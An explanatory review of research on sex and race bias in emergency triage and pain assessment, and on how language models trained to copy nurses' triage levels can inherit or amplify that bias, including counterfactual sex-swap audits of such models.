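A nurse who underrates a patient's pain may also underrate the patient's urgency. *Sex bias in pain management decisions* (Guzikevits and colleagues, 2024) examines the treatment of women's pain using both patient records and an experiment. In 21,851 records of patients who came to emergency departments in two countries with pain, doctors of both sexes prescribed less pain relief to women than to men, even after adjustment for pain scores. Nurses were also 10% less likely to record pain scores for women than for men. The prescribing gap appeared at every pain score and in every age group, according to King's College London's *Study finds women less likely to be prescribed pain relief than men*.

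The researchers then gave written cases to 109 nurses, who judged women's pain to be less intense than men's. This result makes it more likely that staff underrate women's pain in practice, although the nurses rated pain rather than urgency.

Other experiments found the opposite. About 1,200 physicians in *The relationship between different facets of empathy, pain perception and compassion fatigue* rated women's pain slightly higher than men's, a difference that came mainly from female physicians. *Medical student perceptions of gender and pain*, a systematic review, reports that a patient's gender influenced students' judgements in eight of nine studies, including two in which they gave women lower pain ratings. Hostility towards women may explain little of these differences. In *The influence of patient sex, provider sex, and sexist attitudes*, an experiment with virtual patients, decisions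 about pain treatment varied with the sex of the patient and the clinician but not with the clinician's sexist attitudes.

Research on race and pain has focused on false beliefs about biology. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 222 White American medical students and residents read two cases, a broken ankle and a kidney stone. One patient was Black and the other White, and the researchers varied which patient had which problem. Participants rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a treatment. The researchers counted a treatment as accurate if it included a narcotic painkiller, which most of a panel of ten experienced physicians had recommended.

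Participants then judged 15 statements about biological differences between Black and White people. Eleven were false, including the claim that Black people have thicker skin, and half the participants thought one or more of these false statements were at least possibly true.

Overall, participants did not rate the Black patient's pain lower than the White patient's. Those with more false beliefs than average rated it about half a point lower and were 15 percentage points less likely to recommend accurate treatment for the Black patient. Those with fewer false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher and recommended equally accurate treatment for both patients. The two groups gave the Black patient similar pain ratings and differed mainly over the White patient, whose pain was rated higher by participants with more false beliefs.

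Hoffman and colleagues did not randomly assign the false beliefs, so something else about the people who held them could explain their bias. The treatment result is also fragile, because it narrowly missed statistical significance when they reanalysed it with logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes.

*False beliefs are associated with racial bias in pain assessment and treatment* (Trawalter, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) later examined the non-White participants in the same study. They held false beliefs to a similar extent, but those beliefs did not predict bias in their ratings or treatment. Non-White trainees may not have used the beliefs, or may have corrected for them. In earlier experiments, both Black and White Americans, including nurses, assumed that Black people feel less pain. *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012)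 traced this assumption to beliefs about status and hardship rather than race itself.

### What an invented case leaves out

A clinician reading a case at a computer has no queue and no interruptions, which could hide bias. Gonzalez, Deno and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pilot investigation into the influence of racial implicit bias* that people with time to think can act on their belief in equal treatment, but tired or hurried people rely more on mental shortcuts, which are more open to stereotypes.

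For the experiment, 75 early-career physicians in New York examined Black and White actors by video call, with time limits and interruptions. One actor played a patient whose heart problem felt like stomach pain, and revealed the most telling symptoms only if the physician asked. The physicians then took implicit bias tests, which measure how quickly people associate Black or White faces with good or bad words, or with being cooperative patients.

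Physicians with more bias on these tests did not reason significantly worse about Black patients. The strongest sign of a link, a correlation of 0.36 for the Black heart patient, came from 25 physicians and could be due to chance. The conditions were demanding enough to produce bias, because the team had earlier revised the scenarios until physicians communicated worse with Black patients. But the result does not show that Black and White patients received equally good decisions. If every physician had treated Black patients slightly worse, regardless of test score, there would be no correlation.

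*Potential Racial Bias During Pediatric Emergency Care* (Patel, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) made the case more realistic by using a manikin of a critically ill baby and an actor playing the parent. Nineteen new paediatric residents each treated either a dark-skinned or a light-skinned manikin with a severe infection. Most care did not differ significantly between the two groups. All ten residents with the dark-skinned manikin gave oxygen, compared with five of the nine with the light-skinned one, perhaps because residents more often suspected a breathing problem in the dark-skinned baby. When the baby's heart stopped, four of the ten residents with the dark-skinned manikin began chest compressions, compared with eight of the nine with the light-skinned one. That difference would be alarming in a larger study, but here a few less skilled residents in one group could have caused it.

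Participants may also guess an experiment's purpose and adjust their answers. This was a particular risk in Hoffman and colleagues' study, where each participant read about one Black and one White patient, with the race stated. The researchers suggest that participants who rated the Black patient's pain higher may have been compensating for inequalities they knew about. Coisy's respondents each saw only one picture, which made the purpose harder to guess.

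Volunteers may also differ from other clinicians. Only 24% of the nurses invited to watch the filmed ESI cases took part, and those who care most about fairness may have been more likely to accept. Their choices had no practical consequences, such as having to find a bed, because the patients were fictional.

These limits mostly make bias look smaller than it is, but the lack of detail in a written case could exaggerate it. At a real triage desk, nurses can see how a patient moves and breathes, and can ask follow-up questions. In *The Australasian Triage Scale* (2004), nurses chose the expected level in about 66% of computer cases with photographs and 55% of cases with text alone. With less information, nurses may also rely more on the patient's race or sex.

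### How the experiments compare with the records

Experiments and patient records both suggest that nurses give Black adults lower priority than White adults with similar needs. For chest pain, the gap was 11 points in Coisy's experiment and the equivalent of about seven in the north-eastern American records that Joseph and colleagues studied. Hidden differences in illness could explain the gap in the records but not the one in the experiment. However, Coisy's experiment was European, and the American experiment with filmed patients had a similar but inconclusive result.

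That experiment was unlikely to detect a gap as small as the one in the Kaiser records, where Black patients had an 18% higher risk of undertriage (roughly 3.7% of visits instead of 3.1%). By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference reliably would take about 16,000 ratings for each group, and the filmed cases produced about 240. An experiment this small can therefore find no significant bias even when a bias of that size affects thousands of real patients.

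For women with chest pain, the experiments have conflicting results, as do the records. Coisy's 13-point gap is close to the 12- and 14-point gaps between men and women with heart attacks in Victoria. In Western Australia, the gap between matched men and women was only two points, perhaps because firm guidance leaves clinicians less room to hesitate than they had in Coisy's case.

Respondents in Coisy's study gave North African patients about the same priority as White patients. This is surprising, given the "Mediterranean syndrome" stereotype that French nurses described in interviews. Respondents may have set the stereotype aside, or a still picture may not have triggered it, since it concerns how people express pain.

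None of these experimenters varied the patient's language, so their results cannot explain the higher undertriage among children whose families prefer a language other than English. They also did not test ambulance crews, whose records show some of the widest gaps by age.

### Whether experience reduces the bias

Medical training seems to remove false beliefs more reliably than it removes bias. In Hoffman and colleagues' study, first-year students accepted 15% of the false statements on average, third-year students 5% and residents 7%. Yet stage of training was almost uncorrelated with racial bias in pain ratings (0.03) or treatment (0.01). The link between beliefs and bias was weak, so a fall in false beliefs might have reduced bias too little to detect. The study also compared different people at each stage rather than following the same students through training.

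Evidence on experienced nurses is mixed. Arslanian-Engoren found that nurses' personal characteristics made no difference to their decisions about men and women with possible heart attacks. But many of the nurses who told her they first suspected gallbladder trouble or anxiety in women had worked in emergency departments for 15 to 20 years. Gonzalez and Patel tested only people early in their careers, so their results cannot show what happens later in a career.

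Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained AI models on emergency department records and then changed the patient's sex in the triage notes. The models assigned women less urgent triage levels than men with the same condition, but the gap was smaller for notes by more experienced nurses. This is the clearest sign that experience reduces bias, though it comes from models rather than an experiment on nurses.

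## What a model can and cannot learn from an expert's decisions

An AI system that learns triage by imitation starts from patients' records and the level that a nurse or doctor gave each patient. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match those levels as closely as possible. A simple formula for what goes into each level helps to explain which parts of an expert's judgement, and which biases, the model picks up:

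*score = recorded need + unrecorded knowledge + group shift + noise*

Recorded need is the triage level that the vital signs, complaint and notes would justify on their own. Unrecorded knowledge is the adjustment an expert makes for things nobody wrote down, such as grey skin or breathless speech. The group shift, or bias, is what the expert adds or subtracts because of the patient's sex, race, age or language when the medical need is the same. Noise is chance variation, for example from tiredness.

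A higher ESI level is less urgent, so a positive group shift means a longer wait. The formula treats levels as numbers, which the Emergency Nurses Association warns against, but the same reasoning applies if "score" means the chance that a patient gets level 2.

### How the group shift reaches the model

Suppose thousands of men and women have records that are identical except for sex. Their recorded need averages 2.5, nurses add 0.2 to women's scores, and the effect of unrecorded knowledge averages zero for both sexes. Noise makes individual scores vary, but it cancels out across so many patients, so the average score is 2.5 for men and 2.7 for women.

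A model minimizes its total squared error by predicting those averages. If it predicted 2.5 for everyone, its predictions for women would be too low, and further training would push them towards 2.7. The model learns the bias because the bias helps it predict what nurses do, and more data of the same kind only makes it reproduce the bias more precisely.

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove a similar result for police searches. In their model, officers decide whom to search using recorded facts, unrecorded impressions, and the pedestrian's race. The more biased the officers are against Black pedestrians, the more likely a model trained on their decisions is to predict that a Black pedestrian will be searched. This remains true when the officers' judgements are noisy.

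The researchers checked the result with New York police data. They simulated officers with different amounts of bias and hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model. As the bias grew, the model placed more Black pedestrians in the half of people it rated most likely to be searched. Their better-known finding, that a model can reverse a human bias, applies to models trained on what the searches found.

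### Why unrecorded knowledge looks like bias

A model trained on these triage records has only the total gap of 0.2 to learn from, and that gap could have several causes.

| Possible cause | Group shift for women | Unrecorded knowledge, women compared with men | Gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses underrate women's need | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Women with this record look less ill in person | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
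| Women look more ill in person, but nurses underrate them | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

All three causes produce the same records, so a larger model or more records cannot distinguish them. If women look more ill in person, the bias is larger than the gap.

Imitation can also create a bias that the nurse did not have. Suppose that, among patients whose records differ only by sex, a nurse gives level 2 to everyone who is grey and sweating and level 3 to everyone else. If 50% of the men and 30% of the women are grey and sweating, the nurse gives level 2 to a larger share of men without any bias. A model with no information about the patient's skin learns the average for each sex, which is a 50% chance of level 2 for men and 30% for women. It then gives a grey, sweating woman a lower chance of level 2 than a grey, sweating man, although the nurse would give level 2 to both.

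Models can pick up other misleading substitutes for what the expert saw. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated ant-like robot in a maze. The expert steering the robot knows which way it is facing, but the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. During training, the compass readings happen to correlate with the expert's turns. When the wind changes, ordinary imitators steer the robot into walls and almost never reach the goal. The paper's methods ignore the compass and achieve 90% of the expert's success rate on average.

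*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) provides an exact test of whether imitation can work when the expert and the learner observe different things, but the test requires assumptions about what causes what. In triage, someone would have to know which unrecorded signs nurses use and how those signs differ between groups, which is usually the point in dispute.

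*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses the history of earlier steps to account for both information that only the expert saw and noise hidden from everyone. The method suits a robot that acts thousands of times in a row better than it suits triage, where a nurse makes one decision about each patient.

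Experiments with invented patients avoid the problem. Coisy's respondents had no unrecorded knowledge that could differ between groups, apart from any peculiarity of the faces in the pictures, so the gap in their answers measures the group shift. But it does so for only one case of chest pain, and a hospital's records contain thousands of different cases.

### Many experts or one

Each expert's group shift has a part that colleagues share and a part that is personal. Pooling many experts' decisions largely cancels out the personal parts and the noise, but the shared part remains. The racial gaps in the Kaiser and veterans' records are averages over many nurses, so any bias they contain is the shared kind, which pooling does not remove.

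Pooling many people's decisions can still make a model much better than the people it copies. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (*Transcendence*, 2024) trained a model on online chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000. When they made it nearly always choose the move it considered most likely, it played at a rating of about 1,500. The method works like a majority vote. Weak players make different mistakes, so the most likely move is often a good one that many of them would find. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outplay them, and the researchers found that the method needs enough variety in the data.

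A majority vote corrects errors only if people make different ones. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of a set of facts and were independently wrong about the rest. A model trained on what they wrote answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The researchers add that real people often share misconceptions, in which case a majority vote may not help. If most nurses suspect anxiety when a woman has vague chest pain, a model that follows the majority will reproduce that judgment.

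Abreu and colleagues also found that a model can overcome widespread misconceptions if people write mainly about what they know best. A lawyer, for example, is more likely than other people to comment on the law. Triage records may offer less of this benefit, because a nurse generally has to score whichever patient comes next.

A model that copies a single trusted expert inherits all of that expert's bias between patient groups, which may be smaller or larger than average. The case for choosing one expert depends on how much experts differ in bias, and few studies of human triage measure this. Vigil and colleagues measured how much nurses differ in overall strictness, but did not report how much the gap between Black and White patients varies from nurse to nurse.

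An individual's bias is also hard to detect. Suppose an expert gives level 2 to 55% of men and 45% of women with the same presentation. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 390 cases of each sex to detect that difference reliably. In about 64% of samples with only 20 of each, even an unbiased expert who gives level 2 half the time would show a gap of at least 10 points in either direction. A model trained on so few cases could learn a bias that the expert does not have.

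### How choosing the likeliest level changes a gap

The majority vote that removes individual mistakes can also turn a small bias into a large one. Suppose nurses give level 2 to 55% of men and 45% of women with the same presentation, and level 3 to the rest. A model that learns these rates exactly will predict a 55% chance of level 2 for a man and 45% for a woman. If the system outputs the most likely level, every man with that presentation gets level 2 and every woman gets level 3, which widens the gap from 10 percentage points to 100.

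| Nurses give level 2 to | Nurses' gap | Model gives level 2 to | Model's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of men, 45% of women | 10 points | All men, no women | 100 points |
| 51% of men, 49% of women | 2 points | All men, no women | 100 points |
| 70% of men, 60% of women | 10 points | Everyone | None |
| 40% of men, 30% of women | 10 points | Nobody | None |

The gap grows when the nurses' rates for men and women fall on opposite sides of 50%, and disappears when they fall on the same side. Even then, the result may be bad for patients. If nurses put 40% of men and 30% of women on level 2, the model puts everyone on level 3, including patients whom some nurses had rightly put on level 2.

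In Coisy's experiment, more than half of the respondents assigned level 1 or 2 to men and to White patients, while slightly less than half did so for women and for Black patients. A model that learned those percentages by sex and always picked the more common answer would assign level 1 or 2 to all the men and none of the women. If it went by race instead, it would assign those levels to all the White patients and none of the Black patients.

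An overall average can hide this effect. For example, nurses might see nine equally common presentations and give level 2 to 15% of men with the first, 25% with the second, and so on up to 95%, with the rate for women always 10 points lower. A model that outputs the most likely level treats men and women alike in eight of the nine. In the other, where the rates are 55% and 45%, it gives level 2 to every man and no woman. Its average gap is 11 points, almost the same as the nurses' 10, but it falls entirely on women with that one presentation.

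A designer could have the system choose levels at random in the proportions it has learned. This would keep the gap at 10 points, but two patients with identical records could get different levels by luck. A designer who worries more about undertriage could instead give level 2 whenever its predicted chance is at least 40%. Everyone in the 55/45 example would then get level 2, but a presentation with rates of 45% and 35% would put men and women at different levels.

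### A person's goals and a person's errors

A more ambitious system would use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, to work out what a trusted expert is trying to achieve and then do it without the expert's mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's goals, even to an observer who can predict everything the person will do.

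"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person as a goal combined with a "planner", the process that turns the goal into actions, including any errors along the way. An observer sees only the actions. Suppose a nurse always gives level 2 to men with vague chest pain and the less urgent level 3 to women with the same symptoms. The nurse may want to treat patients by need but underrate women's risk, may judge the risk correctly but want men to go first, or may have no goal and simply follow a habit. All three explanations predict the same level for every patient, so observing more decisions cannot show which is right. A system that wrongly inferred that the nurse wanted men to go first could pursue that goal more efficiently than the nurse did.

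The proof is short. For any goal whatever, one can imagine a planner that ignores the goal and produces exactly the behaviour observed.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such far-fetched possibilities cannot be ruled out by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. "The nurse's goal is to do whatever the nurse does" takes little more than a description of the nurse's behaviour. A realistic account is longer because it must also specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Preferring simplicity does not even separate a goal from its opposite, because a person who wants the reverse and gets everything backwards is almost as easy to describe. The claim that realistic accounts are longer is the least certain step, and they offer it as a conjecture.

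In one of their examples, a poker player, Alice, has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob's cards are probably weaker, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are better.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the test most people would use to settle the question, watching Alice when she knows what Bob is holding, already relies on beliefs about how sensible people act. They call these beliefs "normative assumptions" and argue that people can read one another's motives only because they share them. Their result therefore means that goals can't be learned from behaviour alone, but might be learned if some assumptions are added.

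We can reasonably assume that triage nurses want to treat the most urgent patients first, as the ESI handbook instructs. If so, giving women lower priority than men with the same need is an error. Economists also use assumptions about people's goals to interpret their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone do not reveal both what people want and what they believe, but that beliefs are easier to recover when the goal is known, as when a player is trying to win a game.

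The assumption that nurses care only about medical urgency does not suit every decision. Some French nurses, for example, said they might move elderly patients up the queue out of kindness. A system built on that assumption would treat this as a mistake and remove it, while one built to treat everything nurses do as intended would keep it, along with any prejudice. Somebody has to decide whether such kindness belongs in triage, because the answer can't be determined from the scores.

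### Attempts to learn people's biases

Researchers have tried to get round the problem by adding a few assumptions and learning the rest. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people who moved around small grids in search of rewards. Some were overconfident, for instance, and others short-sighted. Each method inferred what the simulated people wanted, and the researchers calculated how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing those goals.

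| What the method assumes | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| People always make the best choice | 67% |
| People make better choices more often than worse ones | 80% |
| Bias unknown, but goals known for some tasks | 90% |
| Bias and goals unknown, but people are close to making the best choice | 86% |
| Bias and goals unknown, with no starting assumption that people choose well | 3% |

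The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's result in practice, since the method failed almost completely without an assumption linking behaviour to goals. When it had such an assumption, learning the bias worked better on average than assuming the wrong bias. Shah and colleagues still called their findings mixed, because the neural network that learned the bias planned imperfectly. For simulated people who made the best choices, the method, when given some known goals, earned 87% of the possible reward, compared with 98% for exact planning.

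The method in *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) later came close to the maximum on the same test. It learns from examples of behaviour paired with known goals, without modelling how people err, and can then infer goals from new behaviour of the same kind. A triage version could learn from cases that a nurse had scored and whose correct levels were known from another source. Designers would still have to agree on those correct levels, and a nurse may make different errors on written cases than at a busy desk.

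Another approach gives less weight to human judgements that are likely to be biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns AI systems trained on human feedback, warns against doing this for a whole type of situation, because it also discounts the judgements of people who avoided the bias. If a designer discounted every score for women with chest pain, the model would learn less from the nurses who had judged those women correctly.

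Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that an observer who sees only a person's choices can do no better than guess whether they reflect a fixed bias or different circumstances. For example, a nurse who perceives all women's symptoms as milder than they are makes the same choices as an accurate nurse in a hospital where women's symptoms really are milder. Observers can learn more if they can also intervene.

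Biechy and colleagues then consider confirmation bias, the tendency to dismiss evidence against what one already believes. If an observer makes one option fail repeatedly, an unbiased person gives it up, while a person with strong confirmation bias dismisses the failures and keeps choosing it. This test can miss a fixed bias. A paired-case test is better for detecting one because it changes the patient's group but keeps the symptoms the same.

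### Why deleting the patient's group is not enough

Removing the patient's sex or race from the data may not stop a model from applying a group shift, because other details can act as proxies that reveal the group indirectly. A preferred language or a home address may suggest ethnicity, and a history of pregnancy reveals sex. Written notes contain many more clues. In the Bordeaux records that Guerra-Adames and colleagues used, French grammar marks the patient's sex in articles, adjectives and participles throughout the text.

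Rambachan and Roth point out that deleting a patient's group from the record changes nothing if the remaining details reveal it perfectly. If they reveal it imperfectly, the model applies part of the shift to everyone, and more of it to patients whose records more closely resemble those of the affected group.

Suppose half the patients are women, nurses add 0.2 of a triage level for women, and the rest of the record indicates a patient's sex correctly 90% of the time. A model trained on the nurses' decisions without the sex field adds 0.18 to any record that looks female and 0.02 to any that looks male. On average, women get 0.164 and men 0.036, so nearly two-thirds of the original gap remains. The one man in ten whose record looks female gets 0.18, although the nurses added nothing for men.

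If nothing in the records indicated sex, the model would add 0.1 for everyone. This would close the gap, but men would wait longer than the nurses intended, and women would still wait longer than they should.

Removing every marker of a trait such as sex can reduce bias by some measures. When Guerra-Adames and colleagues retrained a triage model on records with the signs of sex neutralised, the gap between its predictions for men and women disappeared. But removing markers can also remove information that nurses properly use. A model without the patient's age, for example, could not account for the fact that some blood pressures are worrying only in older people.

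### When the notes are already biased

The formula treats recorded need as a fact about the patient, but a nurse wrote much of the record. A nurse who suspects anxiety in a woman may write "tearful, vague chest discomfort", but write "pressing chest pain, sweating" about a man with the same symptoms. The woman's record then supports a less urgent level, and the group shift becomes part of what looks like medical evidence. A model can learn to give the woman a low priority from those words alone, even if its input doesn't include her sex.

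Missing information can have a similar effect. *Sex bias in pain management decisions* found that nurses record pain scores less often for women than for men. A model that has learned to treat a missing score as a sign of mild pain will therefore underrate the pain of more women than men.

Paired-case tests of a model can miss bias in how nurses describe patients. A researcher who changes "she" to "he" in a note leaves "tearful" and "vague" in both versions. If nurses rate women 0.2 of a level too low, and half of that comes from how they describe women's symptoms, the test finds a gap of only 0.1. To find the rest, the researcher would need a description of the patient from another source, such as a recording of the interview or a second nurse's independent notes.

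## Models trained to reproduce triage nurses' scores

A language model can learn to copy triage nurses' scores from a modest number of examples. Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026), in *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, used 2,083 visits from MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from a Boston hospital. They took eight small models already trained on general text and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, to predict the nurse's ESI level. The smallest model matched the nurse in 29% of test cases before fine-tuning and 65% afterwards. The fine-tuned models also identified some level 1 patients whom two of Anthropic's general Claude models had missed.

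Studies like this treat the nurse's triage level as the right answer, so a model is marked wrong when it corrects a nurse's mistake. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) saw a possible sign of this with the general model GPT-4o in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*. When they told it to reason step by step, its agreement with the nurses in MIMIC-IV fell from 57% to 51%, while its accuracy on practice cases from the ESI handbook rose from 79% to 81%. They suggest that faulty levels in the hospital records may partly explain the difference.

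A model can reproduce nurses' scores without being trained to. When Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o each new case along with 40 similar past patients and their triage levels, it matched the nurses 68% of the time, compared with 64% for a small model they had fine-tuned.

Researchers can also replace the nurses' scores before training. For *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues had three senior physicians re-score 657 visits to a hospital in Lille, using transcripts of the nurse's interview, vital signs and demographic details. The physicians initially disagreed on 24% of the cases, which they settled by discussion and majority vote. The best model reportedly agreed with them 90% of the time, but it scored perfectly on its training cases and only about 0.5 on new ones, which suggests that it had memorised the training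 cases. The paper also reports that the nurses and the physicians assigned exactly the same number of patients to each level, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that they agreed poorly. Even with better data, a vote among physicians would keep any bias they share.

### A copy of Bordeaux's nurses

High agreement with nurses does not show whether a model has copied their biases. Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained a model to reproduce the scores of triage nurses at Bordeaux University Hospital so that they could look for sex bias. They began with 520,621 adult visits and kept 144,888. They excluded, among others, level 1 patients, whom staff often take straight to resuscitation without formal triage. They also excluded patients with conditions that only one sex can have, such as pregnancy, because those records would have made no sense with the patient's sex changed.

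The team fine-tuned Mistral NeMo, a language model with 12 billion parameters, on half of these visits. The input included the patient's complaint, history, vital signs, age and sex, how crowded the department was, and the nurse's sex, experience and training. The model was trained to output the triage level the nurse gave.

On the other half of the visits, its agreement with the nurses was 0.718, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is what chance would produce, and larger disagreements lower the score more. Published studies report agreement of between 0.61 and 0.81 among human triage staff, so the model agreed with the nurses about as well as they tend to agree with each other. Two larger models did no better.

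A second language model then switched the patients' sex in the test records and left the medical content unchanged. Two reviewers, one of them an emergency physician, checked 500 of the rewritten records. They found missed words in a few but classed none as a failure. The team repeated the procedure with MIMIC-IV. The shares of pairs in this table combine the published rates for originally male and originally female patients.

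| | Bordeaux | Boston (MIMIC-IV) |
|---|---|---|
| Records tested | 72,444 | 38,216 |
| Agreement with nurses | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| Female version got the less urgent level | 4.8% of pairs | 15.2% of pairs |
| Male version got the less urgent level | 3.7% of pairs | 13.0% of pairs |
| Net disadvantage for the female version | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |
| Average difference | 0.011 of a level | 0.022 of a level |

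The flip rate, or share of pairs in which the level changed, was 8.4% in Bordeaux and 28.2% in Boston. Most of these changes cancel out. In every 1,000 Bordeaux pairs, the female version fared worse in about 48 and the male version in about 37, a net difference of 11, or 1.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the net difference is 0.9 to 1.3 points in Bordeaux and 1.7 to 2.7 in Boston, so neither gap is probably due to chance in which records were chosen.

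The Boston model probably changed its answers more often because more of its patients were borderline between two triage levels. It matched the nurses' scores less closely, and nearly nine in ten of its patients were on level 2 or 3. The team also used discharge notes, which were written after the visit, and removed sections that would not have been relevant at triage. The Boston result shows that the method works elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence about what happens at an American triage desk.

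In both places the gap was widest among level 3 patients and negligible among the most urgent. The French scale permits a longer wait at level 4 than at level 3, whereas the ESI sets no waiting times.

*Cognitive biases in healthcare* (2025), a press release from the French health research institute Inserm, gives larger figures for Bordeaux from an earlier version of the study. That version used more than 480,000 visits and a different model, which classed about 5% of women as less critical than men with identical records and 1.81% as more critical. The current paper filters the records more strictly and combines both directions of the swap into a single rate.

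### Whether the gap came from the nurses

Rewriting the notes could itself have changed some of the model's answers. In one test, Guerra-Adames and colleagues removed the patient's sex field and changed only the wording of the notes. On balance, the model gave more urgent levels, by 10 points when men became women and by 12 when women became men. A shift that is almost the same in both directions cannot be a preference for one sex and is more likely a side effect of editing the record, though the team concludes that the wording and the sex field affect the model's scores in opposite directions. Testing both directions largely cancels such side effects, and the average difference that remained between the female and male versions in this test could have been zero. With the notes removed and only the sex field changed, the difference was 0.006 of a level. The full gap appeared only when the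 field and the notes changed together.

Mistral NeMo could also have picked up a bias from the general text it learned from before it was trained on patient records. To check this, the team trained a much smaller model from scratch, using only Bordeaux records. Both models moved patients to a less urgent level more often when a man was changed to a woman than in the reverse swap, by 1.1 points for Mistral NeMo and 1.0 for the smaller model. They also moved patients to a more urgent level more often when a woman was changed to a man, by 1.0 and 0.4 points respectively, though the 0.4 could be zero. The smaller model showed much of the same bias without any general text, which suggests that the records are the main source. However, the two models also differ in size and design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the general text.

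The effect of the patient's sex also varied with the nurse's sex. In records from female nurses, changing the patient from a man to a woman made the level less urgent on balance by 1.6 points, and changing a woman to a man made it more urgent by 1.0. In records from male nurses, both figures were close to zero. Guerra-Adames and colleagues find this reassuring, because a random quirk of the model would be unlikely to depend on who did the triage. But male nurses handled only about a fifth of the records, so the figures for them are less certain, and the study cannot explain the difference. In the first version of the study, they also found a larger gap when patients reported more pain.

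The hardest objection is that men who come to an emergency department may be more seriously ill than women on average, so rating them as more urgent could be correct. The team replies that both versions of a pair have the same record, so differences in average illness cannot cause the gap. This is true of illness in the record, but not of signs that only the nurse saw. The team acknowledges that the model has no information about the patient's voice, visible distress or demeanour. If these differed between men and women with the same record, the 1.1 points could overstate or understate the nurses' bias.

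### Retraining without the patient's sex

Guerra-Adames and colleagues then retrained the Boston model on records without the sex field and with neutral words in place of gendered ones. The original model rated men as 0.033 of a level more urgent than women on average, and retraining reduced the difference to 0.0005. Agreement with the nurses rose slightly, from 0.603 to 0.627.

Unlike the paired test, these averages compare real men with real women, who may differ in how ill they are. But when sex was left out, the women's records looked as urgent as the men's, so recorded differences in illness do not explain why the first model rated men as more urgent. Including sex also seems to have done little to help the model copy the nurses' scores.

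The result also suggests that the remaining details were not strong proxies for sex. In the earlier worked example, such details preserved nearly two-thirds of the gap after the sex field was removed. Here, the upper end of the confidence interval for the remaining gap is 0.013 of a level, or about 40% of the original gap. But the researchers had already excluded patients with conditions specific to one sex, which would have indicated sex most clearly. They also did not repeat the retraining in French, where many more words indicate the patient's sex.

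### How much a one-point gap matters

Guerra-Adames and colleagues describe their work as a feasibility study and say that an average difference of about 0.01 of a level is unlikely to matter clinically for any individual patient. Applied to every emergency visit by a woman in France, a 1.1-percentage-point gap would mean about 110,000 more visits a year given a less urgent level. They offer this number only to convey scale and warn that it is not a count of harmed patients. They recommend that clinicians who don't know the patient's sex re-score the original and altered notes, and that researchers link any changes to waiting times and outcomes.

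The confidence intervals do not account for how much a gap this small would vary from one training run to the next. That variation is unknown because the team did not repeat the fine-tuning from different random starting points.

The gap is also far smaller than the 13 points in Coisy's experiment with pictures of patients. That experiment used a single ambiguous case, while the Bordeaux test averages over every kind of complaint, and its gap may be larger for some complaints than for others. Pain, nausea, weakness and fever were common words in the records where the female version fared worse, but the researchers only counted words and did not compare groups of complaints. The model's gap does not necessarily equal the nurses' gap, because a model that always picks the most likely level can enlarge or erase a difference.

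### A children's model that ignored irrelevant facts

Fine-tuning on nurses' ESI levels seems to have made another model less biased. In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, on 117,247 visits to a children's hospital, each with the nurse's ESI level, and on 245 cases based on the ESI handbook. Qwen2.5-7B first condensed each visit's record into a short summary.

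Training cut the model's disagreement with the nurses from 52% of cases to 26%. Physicians who reviewed the first 100 test cases also disagreed with the nurses 26% of the time. A version trained only on the handbook cases learned much less, and rated 37% of children as more urgent than the nurses had. The final model therefore learned mostly from the nurses' decisions, and only a little from the official rules. Aljohani and colleagues warn that models trained this way may reproduce existing habits, including frequent overtriage at level 3.

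The same team tested the model for bias in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026). They added one fact at a time to the summaries of 352 visits, such as the child's race, the family's insurance, a need for an interpreter or how busy the department was. They instructed every model to ignore such facts. The fine-tuned model changed its answer in 5.3% of cases, compared with 16.0% before fine-tuning. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger general model, changed its answer in 41%.

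A model that ignored everything added to a record would score well on this test but be useless for triage. To rule this out, the researchers ran positive controls, adding findings that should make a child's case more urgent. The table shows the share of children the model then moved to a more urgent level.

| Added finding | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Having a seizure on arrival | 86% | 100% |
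| New confusion | 78% | 89% |
| Pain of 10 out of 10, cannot be consoled | 64% | 90% |
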